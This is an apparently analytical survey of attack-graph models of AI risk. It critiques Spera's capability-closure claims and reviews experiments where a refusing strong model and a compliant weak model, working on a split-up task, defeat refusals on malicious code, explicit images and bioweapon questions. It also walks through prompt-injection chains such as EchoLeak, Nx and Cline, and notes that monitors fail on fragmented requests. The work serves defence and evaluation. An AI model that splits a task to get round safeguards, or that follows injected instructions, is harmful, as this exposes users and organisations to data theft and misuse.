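For twelve capabilities, two inputs per rule, 5% error and 95% confidence, Spera's formula as stated gives about 415,000 records. Spera miscalculates this as about 6,600, which a call centre could easily collect, by using 288 for the first term instead of 12 to the fourth power, or 20,736. For 1,000 capabilities, the formula gives about 20 trillion records. Spera says the formula overestimates what some kinds of system need, so the true requirement may be much lower.

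Records of past use, however many there are, can reveal a rule only if someone has used the combination it covers. Spera (2026) concedes in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, a companion paper on customer service, that rare combinations are the most likely to be dangerous and may need deliberate probing. The records therefore can't supply the rules that a prediction needs unless someone generalises from them to combinations they don't include.

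### Gains that grow instead of shrinking

Spera also claims that new capabilities bring diminishing returns, meaning that a capability adds less to a large set than to a smaller set within it. The three-node example contradicts this. u₁ and u₂ each add one capability to the closure alone, but together they add three, so u₂ adds two when u₁ is present. In the travel example, the customer profile adds one capability alone and eight when the request interpreter is present.

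AND conditions make gains grow, so the claim conflicts with the paper's central theorem. The mistake arises because Spera's proof relies on the assumption that all finite closure systems share a certain property. The three-node example is a finite closure system that lacks this property.

The error matters because Spera uses the claim to justify a shortcut. If returns did diminish, someone could pick capabilities one at a time, always taking the one that adds most, and be guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible total. With AND conditions, that guarantee fails. Suppose two capabilities unlock 100 others together but none separately, while two different capabilities each unlock one other. Someone making two picks this way would choose the second pair and end up with four capabilities, including the two picked. The first pair would have given 102. An analyst who searched for dangerous combinations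 this way would miss the pairs the theorem is about.

### Checking one set and listing them all

A further claim is that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete. Such problems are the hardest of those whose "no" answers have short proofs, and no known method solves them quickly in every case.

Spera's own definition gives a quick way to check whether an unsafe set of capabilities is minimal. The analyst computes the closure of the set to confirm that it reaches a forbidden goal, then computes the closure again with each member left out in turn. If all of these smaller sets are safe, the original set is minimal. The analyst doesn't need to try removing two or more members at once, since every subset of a safe set is safe. A set of ten capabilities takes eleven closures, and the time for each is roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. If the problem really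 were coNP-complete, this method would prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question.

Spera's other two papers build on these errors. In one, Spera relies on diminishing returns to recommend which offers a customer service system should make, and *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats the claim about coNP-completeness.

Listing every minimal unsafe set can be hard because there may be so many. Suppose a harmful job has 20 necessary parts, and each part has its own two tools, either of which can do it. Choosing one tool for each part gives a minimal unsafe set, so there are 2²⁰ such sets, or just over a million. The rules in Spera's attempted hardness proof can take exactly this form. *Capability Safety as Datalog* states that a program can list all the sets in time that depends on how many there are, but this helps little when there are a million.

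This weakens one of the framework's main practical proposals. Spera recommends computing the full list in advance and then checking whether a new group of agents contains any set on it. But checking a group requires only one closure, not the list. The list would help someone decide in advance which combinations to warn developers about, but near-equivalent tools make it unmanageable for that purpose. An attack graph can hold the same information compactly, with an OR condition for each of the 20 parts and one AND condition joining them.

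### A short list with three entries missing

The companion paper's worked example shows how easily a dangerous combination can be missed. The example is a phone company's customer service system with twelve capabilities and six rules. The system must never change a customer's payment method or export account data in bulk. Spera's list of minimal unsafe sets, which is meant to be complete, has two entries: the payment change itself, and the combination of reading bills and reading payment records, which leads to a bulk export.

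By the paper's own rules, there are five. Working out what a customer wants unlocks reading bills and, when combined with looking up the customer's record, also unlocks reading payment records. Reading bills and reading payment records together lead to the bulk export, so working out what a customer wants and looking up their record are already an unsafe pair. The list also omits the bulk export itself, and the pair of working out what a customer wants and reading payment records.

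The billing, service and payment agents in the example all have the first two capabilities. Each can therefore reach the bulk export alone, although Spera presents them as safe individually and dangerous only in combination. At one point in a sample session, Spera lists both reading bills and reading payment records among the things the system can reach, yet the verdict is still "safe".

This is a false negative in a system small enough to check by hand, and *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats the example without correcting it. The error came from relying on an incomplete ready-made list of unsafe sets, not from the closure method. A program that applied all six rules would have found the export.

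Another part of the companion paper shows how hard it can be to tell which abilities depend on a combination. Spera looks for two agents that can upgrade a customer's service only by working together. The first pair can't do it even jointly. In each of the next two pairs, one agent can do it alone. Only the fourth pair meets the condition, but the formal statement still names the first. Spera sensibly concludes that a joint ability appears only when neither agent holds all the inputs. Security specialists advise giving each agent as few permissions as possible, which Spera points out tends to split the inputs between agents. The same must be true of harmful abilities. Narrow permissions reduce what each agent can do alone but leave more of the remaining danger in combinations, where tests of single agents will miss it.

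Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and states that a provisional patent covers the methods. The companion paper estimates that the methods would be worth $20.7 million a year to a large phone company, but states that this is a projection not based on production data. This commercial interest does not affect the three-node proof, which anyone can check in a minute, but it is a reason to test the practical claims independently.

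### How common AND conditions are

Spera also found AND conditions in 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%) of 900 records from ToolBench and TaskBench, two public benchmarks of how AI systems use software tools. The share was about 47% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

These were ordinary tasks, so an AND condition in such a record might mean only that an agent needs both a price and a visa result before it books a flight. The figure is good evidence that a model of tool use should include AND conditions, but it does not measure how often combinations are dangerous.

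Spera also compared three ways of planning the tasks by counting how often each took a step before all the step's inputs were ready. Among ToolBench records with AND conditions whose branches ran at different speeds, a fixed workflow did this in 38.2% of cases and an ordinary graph in 21.4%. The hypergraph never did, but this result was guaranteed because Spera counted a step as an error only if the hypergraph would have held it back.

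The 42.6% figure is easy to misread. The blog astral100 concluded that checking components one at a time "provably fails" for that share of real agent workflows. *Capability Safety as Datalog* wrongly attributes the figure to the phone company example instead of the public benchmarks. It also describes the planning errors as cases where two safe sets together reached a forbidden result, which is not what Spera originally counted.

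*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) makes more modest use of the theorem. It describes Spera's result as an existence proof on abstract graphs and borrows only the idea of examining an agent's skills as a set. The paper defines ten forbidden patterns, one of which is the ability to read files combined with the ability to send data over a network. A skill with only one of these abilities passes, but installing both kinds of skill in an agent triggers a warning. Since the authors chose the patterns themselves, this warning means that the agent has the abilities needed for a data leak. Someone would still have to test whether an attacker could cause one.

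## Experiments in which combined models did what single models did not

Spera's three-node proof assumes that two safe tools produce harm together. Jones and colleagues looked for such combinations among real models in experiments run in April and May 2024 and published in 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The models are several generations old and the success rates are out of date, but the differences between pairs of models are still informative, and later researchers have built on the method.

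### The threat model and the baselines

In the formal threat model, the attacker calls models from a set M one at a time to get an output o that passes a yes-or-no test (r(o) = 1), such as whether o is a working malicious program. The attacker wins as soon as an output passes and loses after N failed turns. If M contains only one model, this is ordinary single-model misuse, so researchers can compare the same attacker with and without a second model.

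Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a given task if it fails to accomplish that task itself. They rejected a stricter-sounding definition, under which a safe model always refuses to produce malicious output. That definition would classify a spell-checker as unsafe because it corrects harmful text, but would classify a powerful new model that always refused as safe, even if it made existing open-weight models much more dangerous.

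Each experiment paired a strong model that usually refuses malicious requests with a weak model that usually complies, and compared the pair with two single-model baselines. In the whole-task baseline, one model received the entire malicious task in one request. In the divided-task baseline, one model did every part of a task that had been split up. Splitting a task can improve results by itself, and without the divided-task baseline that improvement would be wrongly attributed to the second model.

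### A close look at the vulnerable-code task

The task in the largest experiment was to write programs that do a useful job but contain a particular security flaw. An attacker might try to slip such a program into a shared software project. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, wrote 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged all 12,000 outputs and counted one as a success only if it seemed both to work and to contain the flaw.

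The table gives the success rates in per cent for five open-weight models, alone and with each of three Claude 3 models.

| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, divided task | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
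| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

The best-known result is that Llama 2 70B and Opus together succeeded 43% of the time, while Opus alone never succeeded and Llama alone succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. Llama refused nearly half of the undivided requests, so refusals explain part of its failure there. But when it handled the divided task alone, it refused only 3% of the time and still almost never succeeded, so it mostly lacked the ability. The result follows the pattern in Spera's proof and adds a measured success rate.

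Other rows show a different pattern. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of cases by itself, so testing it alone would already have revealed a risk. Adding Opus roughly doubled its success rate, which is a real increase in risk. Mixtral gained nothing from Haiku, and its 6-point gain from Opus could be due to chance, since the standard error was nearly 4 points.

Mistral and Mixtral scored almost the same alone on both baselines. With Opus, one reached 50% and the other 31%, a difference that the single-model results gave no reason to expect.

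Model size does not reliably predict performance in combination either. Llama 2 13B did worse in combination than the smaller Llama 2 7B, apparently because it refused more often. Even with Opus's work to build on, it refused about 84% of requests, compared with 45% for the 7B model.

Jones and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as both the strong and the weak models improve, but this task provides little evidence about the strong models. For any given weak model, changing the Claude model moved the success rate by less than 10 percentage points, while changing the weak model that worked with Opus moved it by up to 46. To estimate this risk, a developer of strong models would mainly have needed to know which open-weight models were available.

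The judging is a weakness because GPT-4 assessed the programs by reading them, and some of the paper's authors struggled to tell whether a program was correct without AI help. The questions came from Opus, so they may have suited it. It seems unlikely that either problem explains the gap between 3% and 43%, but they could easily account for a difference of a few points.

### Images, hacking scripts and manipulative posts

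The other three tasks used the same baselines. In these pairs, the strong model alone never succeeded more than 1.5% of the time.

| Task | Models | Weak model, whole task | Weak model, divided task | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit images, ordinary activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
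| Explicit images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 54.0 |
| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 2.3 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| Manipulative posts, one reader | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 | 68.0 | 71.7 |
| Manipulative posts, two readers | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

The image results are the most convincing because people judged them. Jones and colleagues labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which models had made each one. Each kind of image had 100 captions, all describing adults.

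For the hacking scripts, Opus wrote 130 tasks and GPT-4 again judged the results. Mixtral's success rate doubled with Opus's help, while Mistral's stayed low. Claude 3 Haiku, working without a second model, succeeded in 3.8% of whole tasks but 10.8% of tasks divided into parts. A single-model evaluation that used only whole tasks would have missed most of the successes on divided tasks.

In the manipulation experiment, models wrote Twitter posts meant to make particular readers think worse of a politician. GPT-4 simulated the readers' reactions from the posting histories of accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation, so the results are weak evidence about real persuasion. For posts aimed at a single reader, Mistral improved by 24 percentage points, of which about 21 came from dividing the task and 3.7 from adding Opus. For posts that had to work on two readers at once, adding Opus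 contributed 8.4 points, about half of the gain. Jones and colleagues describe the benefit of combining as growing from 5% to 33%, but these are relative increases over the divided-task baseline.

### A benchmark for covert misuse

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, objected that newer strong models, such as GPT-4o, did not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues had published, so an attacker could have asked those models directly. Brown and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from questions that met three conditions: weak models usually got them wrong, a safety-trained model refused them, and several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer. About 1% of the candidate questions passed, leaving 65 multiple-choice questions, 50 on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

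The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On the biology questions, GPT-5 alone answered 1.3% correctly because it refused nearly all of them. The pair reached 45.3%, and 50.6% with an improved method of dividing the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.0% alone and 46.0% when paired using the improved method. Pairing raised scores less for models that refused less. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, and the pair reached 82.0%.

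The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what an attacker gains. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, and Qwen scored between 28% and 33% when it handled the divided questions alone, so GPT-5 added about 20 points. Brown and colleagues also checked whether dividing a question raises scores by giving the models more opportunity to think. Dividing lowered the score on questions that a strong model would answer willingly, so the gain on refused questions came from avoiding the refusals.

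The gain also depended on which open-weight model the attacker used. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger relative of the weak model, scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5, and 85% with Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5, but it had refused many of the direct questions. An attacker who removed its refusal training would start from a higher score and gain less.

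The gain was smaller on the cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models being more willing to answer those questions directly, so dividing them helped less. With only 15 questions, each answer changes the score by almost 7 percentage points, so the smaller gain is weak evidence that biology is the more exposed field.

Jones and colleagues did not try hard to jailbreak their strong models (to word a malicious request so that the model complies), and they acknowledged that a good jailbreak might beat a combination. Brown and colleagues compared the two approaches. The best jailbreak of GPT-5 scored 18.7%, far below the combination, but jailbreaks did slightly better than combinations on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining models seems most useful to an attacker when the strong model is hard to jailbreak.

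The benchmark also measured how easily a company could spot the attack. A standard safety filter, Llama Guard 3, could barely tell fragments of harmful questions from fragments of harmless ones. Given one of each, it ranked the harmful fragment as more suspicious about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A monitor that reviewed the most suspicious requests in a user's whole history did better, but at a setting that caught 90% of the attacks, only 13% to 19% of its warnings were correct.

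### Tests on models from 2026

At least two teams have since tested the idea on newer models. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) let an open-weight model run the whole attack and consult GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 when it got stuck. The researchers had removed the refusal training from the open-weight models, and it is still realistic to assume that an attacker could do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove it, but that determined attackers are a concern.

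Russinovich and colleagues used two sets of 43 security tasks. CyBench consists of competition puzzles, and BountyBench of real flaws in real software. For each pair of a strong and a weak model, they kept only tasks that the strong model could solve but refused under an added safety policy, and that the weak model failed in three attempts. In those attempts, the weak model had the same scaffold as in the main test but no other model to consult. The table shows how many of the remaining tasks each weak model solved with help.

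| Weak model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks without help. When they could consult GPT-5.5, Gemma solved three more tasks and Qwen solved no more than before. When Muse-Glimmer and the small Gemma model both consulted GPT-5.5, Muse-Glimmer did much better on CyBench but worse on BountyBench. As with Mistral and Mixtral two years earlier, models that scored the same on their own gained different amounts from a partner.

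The grading is much more reliable than in 2024. BountyBench counts an attack as successful only if it works against the flawed software and fails after the repair. But the refusals were partly artificial. With only the companies' own safeguards in place, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks when asked directly, so an attacker would not have needed a second model for those. The experiment is good evidence that dividing a task can defeat a refusal policy, but weaker evidence that attackers need combinations for tasks like these. The weak models also got three fresh attempts at tasks they had failed, so a few of the successes may be due to luck.

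The team also scored answers to requests related to biological weapons out of 100. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the scaffold and 83.1 with a strong model to consult. The scaffold, which included information about the grading criteria, therefore accounted for more of the improvement than the second model did. Grok-4.3 marked the answers and was also one of the two models consulted. Such scores need caution in any case, because marking can miss errors. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, planted mistakes in chemistry answers and found that a keyword-based marking scheme caught only 10.5% of them. Their main experiment combined models during training instead of during the attack, and closed about 40% of the gap between an open-weight model and a strong model without safeguards.

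*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the strong model. The same open-weight model always split the 600 harmful goals into fragments and assembled the answers, and four AI judges compared the results in pairs. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger models tended to give more useful help. This is better evidence that the strong model matters than the 2024 experiments provided, though the model sizes also ranged much more widely, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters for Qwen3. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the fragments, more than any other model tested, but its answers still compared well. Outright refusals seemed to protect better. DeepSeek's model had the highest rate of outright refusal, 11%, and its help was comparatively less useful.

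Liao and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the risk from a real model can differ from the risk from an ideal one that reproduced its training data perfectly:

|R(model) − R(ideal)| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

Here R is the probability that the assembled answer is harmful, k is the number of fragments, and Δ measures how much worse the real model predicts a whole answer than the ideal model would. As Δ shrinks, the real model's risk must approach the ideal model's. If the training data contain the scattered pieces of a harmful answer, a better model will therefore come closer to supplying them. But the bound is loose. With five fragments and a Δ of 0.4, it equals 1, so it rules nothing out, and a long answer could easily have a larger Δ. The bound also doesn't imply that risk always rises as models improve, because the ideal model's risk may be low.

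### Whether the attacker needs the models

An attacker who knows how to divide a malicious task and what to do with the pieces may be skilled enough to complete it without any models. Jones and colleagues reply that the attacker's own skill is not enough in two situations. One is automation, where a person has to fix a single strategy in advance and apply it to many cases. The other is work beyond human ability.

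The reply about automation fits the experiments well. In the code task, a person chose one way to divide the work and used it for all 300 cases. For the hacking scripts and manipulative posts, the weak model divided the work. The reply about superhuman models was mostly speculation in 2024, since the programming questions were at the level of an advanced university class and many people could have answered them.

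By 2026, the weak model could divide the work, consult the strong model and assemble the answers by itself, so the attacker needed less skill but the weak model needed more. Gemma-4-31B made good use of advice that mostly didn't help Gemma-4-12B. Brown and colleagues used only harmless examples to train their weak model to divide questions better, and also let it ask more questions. Its success rate with OpenAI's o3 rose from 52.0% to 68.8%. The same training brought no clear improvement when the weak model had to answer its own questions, so it had learned to divide tasks without learning more biology.

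Dividing the task is therefore a separate capability, and an attack-graph rule that lists only a strong model and a weak one omits it. Either the attacker or a model can divide the task. If open-weight models become able to run whole attacks alone, the attacker will need neither this skill nor a second model.

### What a graph would have predicted

None of these teams used an attack graph to choose its pairs. Jones and colleagues tried all 15 pairings of five weak models with three strong ones on the code task, and identified the dangerous pairs from the results.

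The obvious rule for a graph would be an AND condition in which a strong model that refuses and a weak model that complies together produce the harmful output. This rule would have flagged all 15 pairs, but only eight beat the weak model's better score alone by at least 10 points. By that arbitrary threshold, the other seven warnings were false positives. The rule would have done better at clearing pairs. When Jones and colleagues combined the Claude models with one another, no pair exceeded 4% on this task, which suggests that a model that complies is a precondition.

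A more accurate rule would need more detailed preconditions. Some are easy to measure on one model at a time, such as how often the weak model refuses the final step. Measuring that would have shown that Llama 2 13B was a poor partner. It is harder to measure how well a model uses another model's help. Mistral and Mixtral looked alike until they were paired with Opus, and Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B looked alike on BountyBench until they could consult GPT-5.5. If an analyst has to test a pair to learn whether the rule applies to it, the graph only records the result. A rule learned from some pairs would be predictive only if it held for untried pairs, and none of these studies tested that.

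## Attack graphs and exploit chains in systems built from AI agents

An analyst may have to test two models together to learn whether the combination is dangerous, but the code of an application built from agents shows which agent passes data to which. In June 2025, Gandhi and colleagues used this information to extend MulVAL to such applications. Their framework, ATAG, can describe an attack that spreads from one agent to the next, but the published case studies covered only attacks the team had designed.

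### What ATAG adds to MulVAL

MulVAL's original facts describe machines, programs and firewalls, while ATAG's describe agents. Some identify the agents that take the user's request and those that deliver the final result, which may be text or an action such as sending an email. Others list the tools each agent holds and the outside services it exchanges data with, such as a website or a mail server. Two agents are linked directly if one passes its output to the other or they share a memory, and indirectly if they exchange data through some other shared resource.

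The remaining facts cover weaknesses. They record which language model each agent runs on, which known attacks work on that model, and which safeguards the agent lacks, such as input sanitisation. Input sanitisation means checking incoming text for hidden instructions before using it.

ATAG has no fact for recording who developed an agent, a model or a tool. An analyst could still use it to model an application built from several companies' products, but would have to track separately which company could repair which part.

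### A database with 44 records

Analysts can look up known bugs in ordinary software using CVE, a public catalogue that numbers each bug. Language models had no equivalent in 2025, which Gandhi and colleagues attributed to how recently multi-agent applications had become popular. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranked the most common weaknesses of language models but described them only in simple terms. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue listed attack techniques without naming the model versions they worked on. An attack graph program needs that detail to determine whether a particular attack works on a particular agent.

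Each record in the team's own database links an attack to a model version and a technique, and most of the other fields describe the circumstances and the damage. For instance, one record covers an attack that plants a malicious file among the documents a model consults. The attack worked 64% of the time on a small Llama 3 model, and the team rated its severity as medium.

When the paper appeared, the database had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own experiments. MulVAL treats anything missing from its facts as false, so a model with no published attacks looks the same as one that resists attack.

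The database records what kinds of tool a model had when an attack succeeded, but the corresponding MulVAL fact used to build the attack graph omits this. ATAG then treats every agent that runs on that model as vulnerable to the attack, whatever the agent's tools or instructions.

### The trip planner, from facts to graph

The first of the two case studies is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. The first agent picks out the destination, dates and interests from the traveller's request. The second researches the destination on the web, and the third writes the itinerary. In the team's attack, someone adds to the traveller's request an instruction that points to a website the attacker controls. The first agent passes the instruction on, the second reads hidden text on the site, and the third recommends a dangerous location to the traveller.

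The graph contains one rule node for each agent, and each is an AND condition:

1. The first agent takes the user's request, lacks input sanitisation and runs on a model with a recorded weakness to injected links. The attacker can therefore plant instructions in it.
2. The second agent receives the first one's output, can reach the internet and runs on a model that attackers can push into contacting malicious sites. The planted instructions therefore give the attacker influence over its research.
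3. The third agent receives that research, delivers the final result and runs on a model with a recorded weakness to malicious content. False information therefore reaches the traveller.

The three steps form a chain, as in MulVAL's three-machine network. The first agent's only error is passing on a sentence it should have removed, so a tester who examined that agent alone might consider the flaw minor.

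The second case study is an automatic email responder with five agents. An orchestrator assigns the work, and the other four fetch, sort and rank emails and draft replies. The attacker only sends emails. The first email gets the application to reveal its internal instructions in a reply, and the second gets the drafting agent to search the mailbox and send back details of confidential messages. The application's attack graph has two harmful results, the leaked instructions and the leaked data.

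### Rules written around the attacks

Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every weakness and attack path they demonstrated, and they regard this as evidence that it can model real threats. But they knew how both applications worked, devised the attacks and wrote the rules that describe them. The case studies therefore show that the language can express such attacks, but leave open whether it would reveal one the researchers hadn't already thought of.

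The published rules closely fit the two attacks. They let an attack start only at the agent that takes the user's request. If the trip planner's first agent sanitised its input, the graph would contain no attack, although the second agent would still be reading web pages written by strangers. In the email responder, the attacker's text arrives in the mailbox, but the graph starts with the orchestrator, which takes the user's request. Checking only users' requests would remove the attack from the graph and leave the emails unchecked. Either result would be a false negative if an attack then succeeded.

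The rules also depend on the order of the agents. If a developer inserted an agent between the first and second that only tidied up the request, the attacker's instruction might well survive. But the second rule would no longer apply, because it requires a direct link from the agent that received the request. MulVAL's rule that an attacker on one machine can reach any machine it is allowed to contact works for chains of any length.

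The email responder's rules also contain an unnecessary precondition. They require the internal instructions to leak before the data can, but in the attack itself those instructions only helped the attacker plan. An attacker who guessed correctly could skip that step.

ATAG can also rank attack paths by risk. It multiplies the risks of a rule's preconditions, and where several rules lead to the same result, it uses the highest of their risks. All eight agents in the case studies ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so the steps were not independent and multiplying would understate the risk. The case studies also did not, therefore, test whether models from different developers become dangerous when combined.

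### Three real chains

Real incidents are a harder test of ATAG's vocabulary because nobody arranged them to suit it. Three have detailed public accounts.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw based on a report by Aim Security, the company that discovered it. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, it could put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software would load the image automatically, and a Microsoft Teams service would pass the request, including the data, to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Aim's researchers built a working demonstration in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed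 the flaw in May, before the details became public. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

Nearly all the components were Microsoft's, so one company could have examined the entire chain. Microsoft had also installed safeguards at several points, including a filter for hidden instructions and a list of approved web addresses, but each one failed or had an exception the attacker could use. ATAG can record that a safeguard is missing, but not that it is present and can fail. If an analyst had correctly entered Copilot's filter as present, the published rules could not have derived the first step of the attack.

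The second chain involved more companies. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several packages belonging to Nx, a software build tool installed about 6 million times a week. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's post-mortem on Nx's own site, describes three conditions that together made this possible. An automated job on the code-hosting site GitHub mishandled text from outsiders, such jobs had permission to change Nx's code, and other software could start the job that published new versions. GitHub had introduced safer default permissions in 2023, but only for new projects. The attackers stole the token, a digital key that let Nx publish on npm, a public registry of software packages.

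The malicious packages were available for four hours. They searched users' computers for passwords and keys and uploaded what they found to public pages on GitHub. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, an attacker then used stolen keys to expose more than 5,500 private code repositories. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* adds that the packages tried to use AI assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon for the search if the user had them installed. In an attack graph, these assistants are alternatives joined by an OR condition. The packages could also search without them, so the theft didn't depend on AI.

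In the third chain, the attacker probably got in through an AI tool. Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers used Anthropic's Claude Code to sort bug reports on GitHub. Willison (2026) explained in *6th March 2026* that anyone could hide instructions to Claude in the title of a bug report, and that Claude had permission to run commands. The sorting job had no access to the key for publishing new versions, which should have limited the damage. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, the attacker is suspected of getting around this by tampering with a cache, a store of files that automated jobs save for later use.

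Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that on 17 February 2026 someone used a compromised npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It differed only in also installing OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent from another project. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Although Cline emphasised that no malicious code was delivered, thousands of developers may have received an agent with full access to their computers without their consent, through a chain of legitimate products from Anthropic, GitHub, Cline and the makers of OpenClaw.

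The table shows which links in these chains ATAG's published additions to MulVAL can name.

| Case | What joined the components | Term in ATAG |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Copilot retrieved an outsider's email | Yes, contact with a mail server |
| EchoLeak | The user's software loaded an image named in Copilot's answer | No |
| EchoLeak | An approved Teams service passed data to an outside address | No |
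| Nx | A GitHub job acted on an outsider's text | No, the job was not an agent |
| Nx | A stolen token allowed publication on npm | No |
| Nx | A malicious package called AI assistants | Partly, as input from a user |
| Cline | Claude read a stranger's bug report | Yes, contact with the internet |
| Cline | Claude could run commands | Yes, a tool that an agent holds |
| Cline | Automated jobs reused files from a cache (suspected) | No, its data links join only agents |
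| Cline | A stolen token allowed publication on npm | No |

ATAG has terms for text entering an agent and for what the agent can do with it. Most of the terms it lacks are for the ordinary software around the agent, which is where one developer's product connected to another's in the Nx and Cline cases.

### Terms for the software supply chain

Another extension of MulVAL covers some of this. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) adds facts for software packages, their build environments and developers' signing keys. Its rules model how a compromise spreads from a build environment to the packages it produces, and from a malicious package to any machine that runs it. One example is the 2023 attack on the phone software company 3CX. A 3CX employee installed another company's program that attackers had tampered with, and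 the attackers used it to reach 3CX's build environment and then its customers. The extension generated a graph of the whole chain, but again only after the attack had happened.

These terms would describe how the Nx and Cline packages reached their users, but they fit the stolen tokens less well. The extension has a term for a stolen signing key, though the malicious Nx packages had no signature showing where they came from, and npm let people install them anyway.

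An analyst couldn't simply load both extensions together, because ATAG redefines some of MulVAL's terms. In MulVAL, "execCode" means that an attacker can run code on a machine, while in ATAG it means that an agent has a certain tool. If both sets of rules ran unchanged, MulVAL could treat an agent as compromised merely because it had a tool.

Analysis time is a further obstacle for large systems. Soeiro and colleagues analysed 3,000 machines with 39,000 different packages in 53 seconds, but needed almost five hours for 15,000 machines with 195,000 packages. Someone also has to describe how each package was built, which may be difficult if the developer keeps that information private.

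### Later tools that test their own predictions

Several newer tools look for attack paths in agents and then test them. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative evaluation. The software reads an agent's code and draws a graph of its components, marking possible weaknesses and existing safeguards. It traces paths from places where outside text can enter to sensitive operations, such as running code or changing files. A language model then writes a test for each path, and the software runs it on the real agent with its safeguards on. A path counts as a vulnerability only if the test causes a security violation, and human experts review the findings.

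In five widely used coding agents, 70 paths led to 44 confirmed vulnerabilities, 12 of which have CVE numbers. If no two paths led to the same vulnerability, at least 26 paths were false positives in the sense used here, though some might have worked with more attempts. The tests allowed at most five turns of interaction. Unlike ATAG's case studies, this experiment could have shown that the graph was wrong, and it apparently was wrong about more than a third of the paths.

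However, most of these findings provide little evidence about combinations. On average, a path contained about two weak components, and in two of the five agents it contained only about one. The team confirmed eight vulnerabilities in Cline, one of the five agents. But the February compromise passed through the automated jobs around the product, while AgentLens starts from the agent's own inputs.

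To measure false negatives, Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens on 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, and it found 15. It produced no false positives, as expected of a tool that reports only what it has triggered. Claude Opus 4.6, the language model that AgentLens uses, found between zero and two of the 20 without the rest of the system. This suggests that AgentLens's results did not come only from published reports in the model's training data. But the full system also ran tests on the agent, so the graph may explain only part of the improvement.

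Scanners' results depend heavily on who chooses the test. *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) describes a scanner that examines an agent's code and settings without running it. On Zhang and Nian's own benchmark, it found 40 of 42 vulnerabilities and raised six false alarms. Lv and colleagues compared it with their own system, AgentLens, on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. None of the scanner's warnings was a real vulnerability, while AgentLens found 11. On the coding agent Aider, the scanner found three and AgentLens eight. A third program, AgentFuzz, traced 171 possible routes through Aider's code to sensitive operations. It wrote 30 test messages for the plausible routes, but none reached its target. Although Lv and colleagues were testing rivals to their own system, these failures show that a connection in the code may not lead to a working attack.

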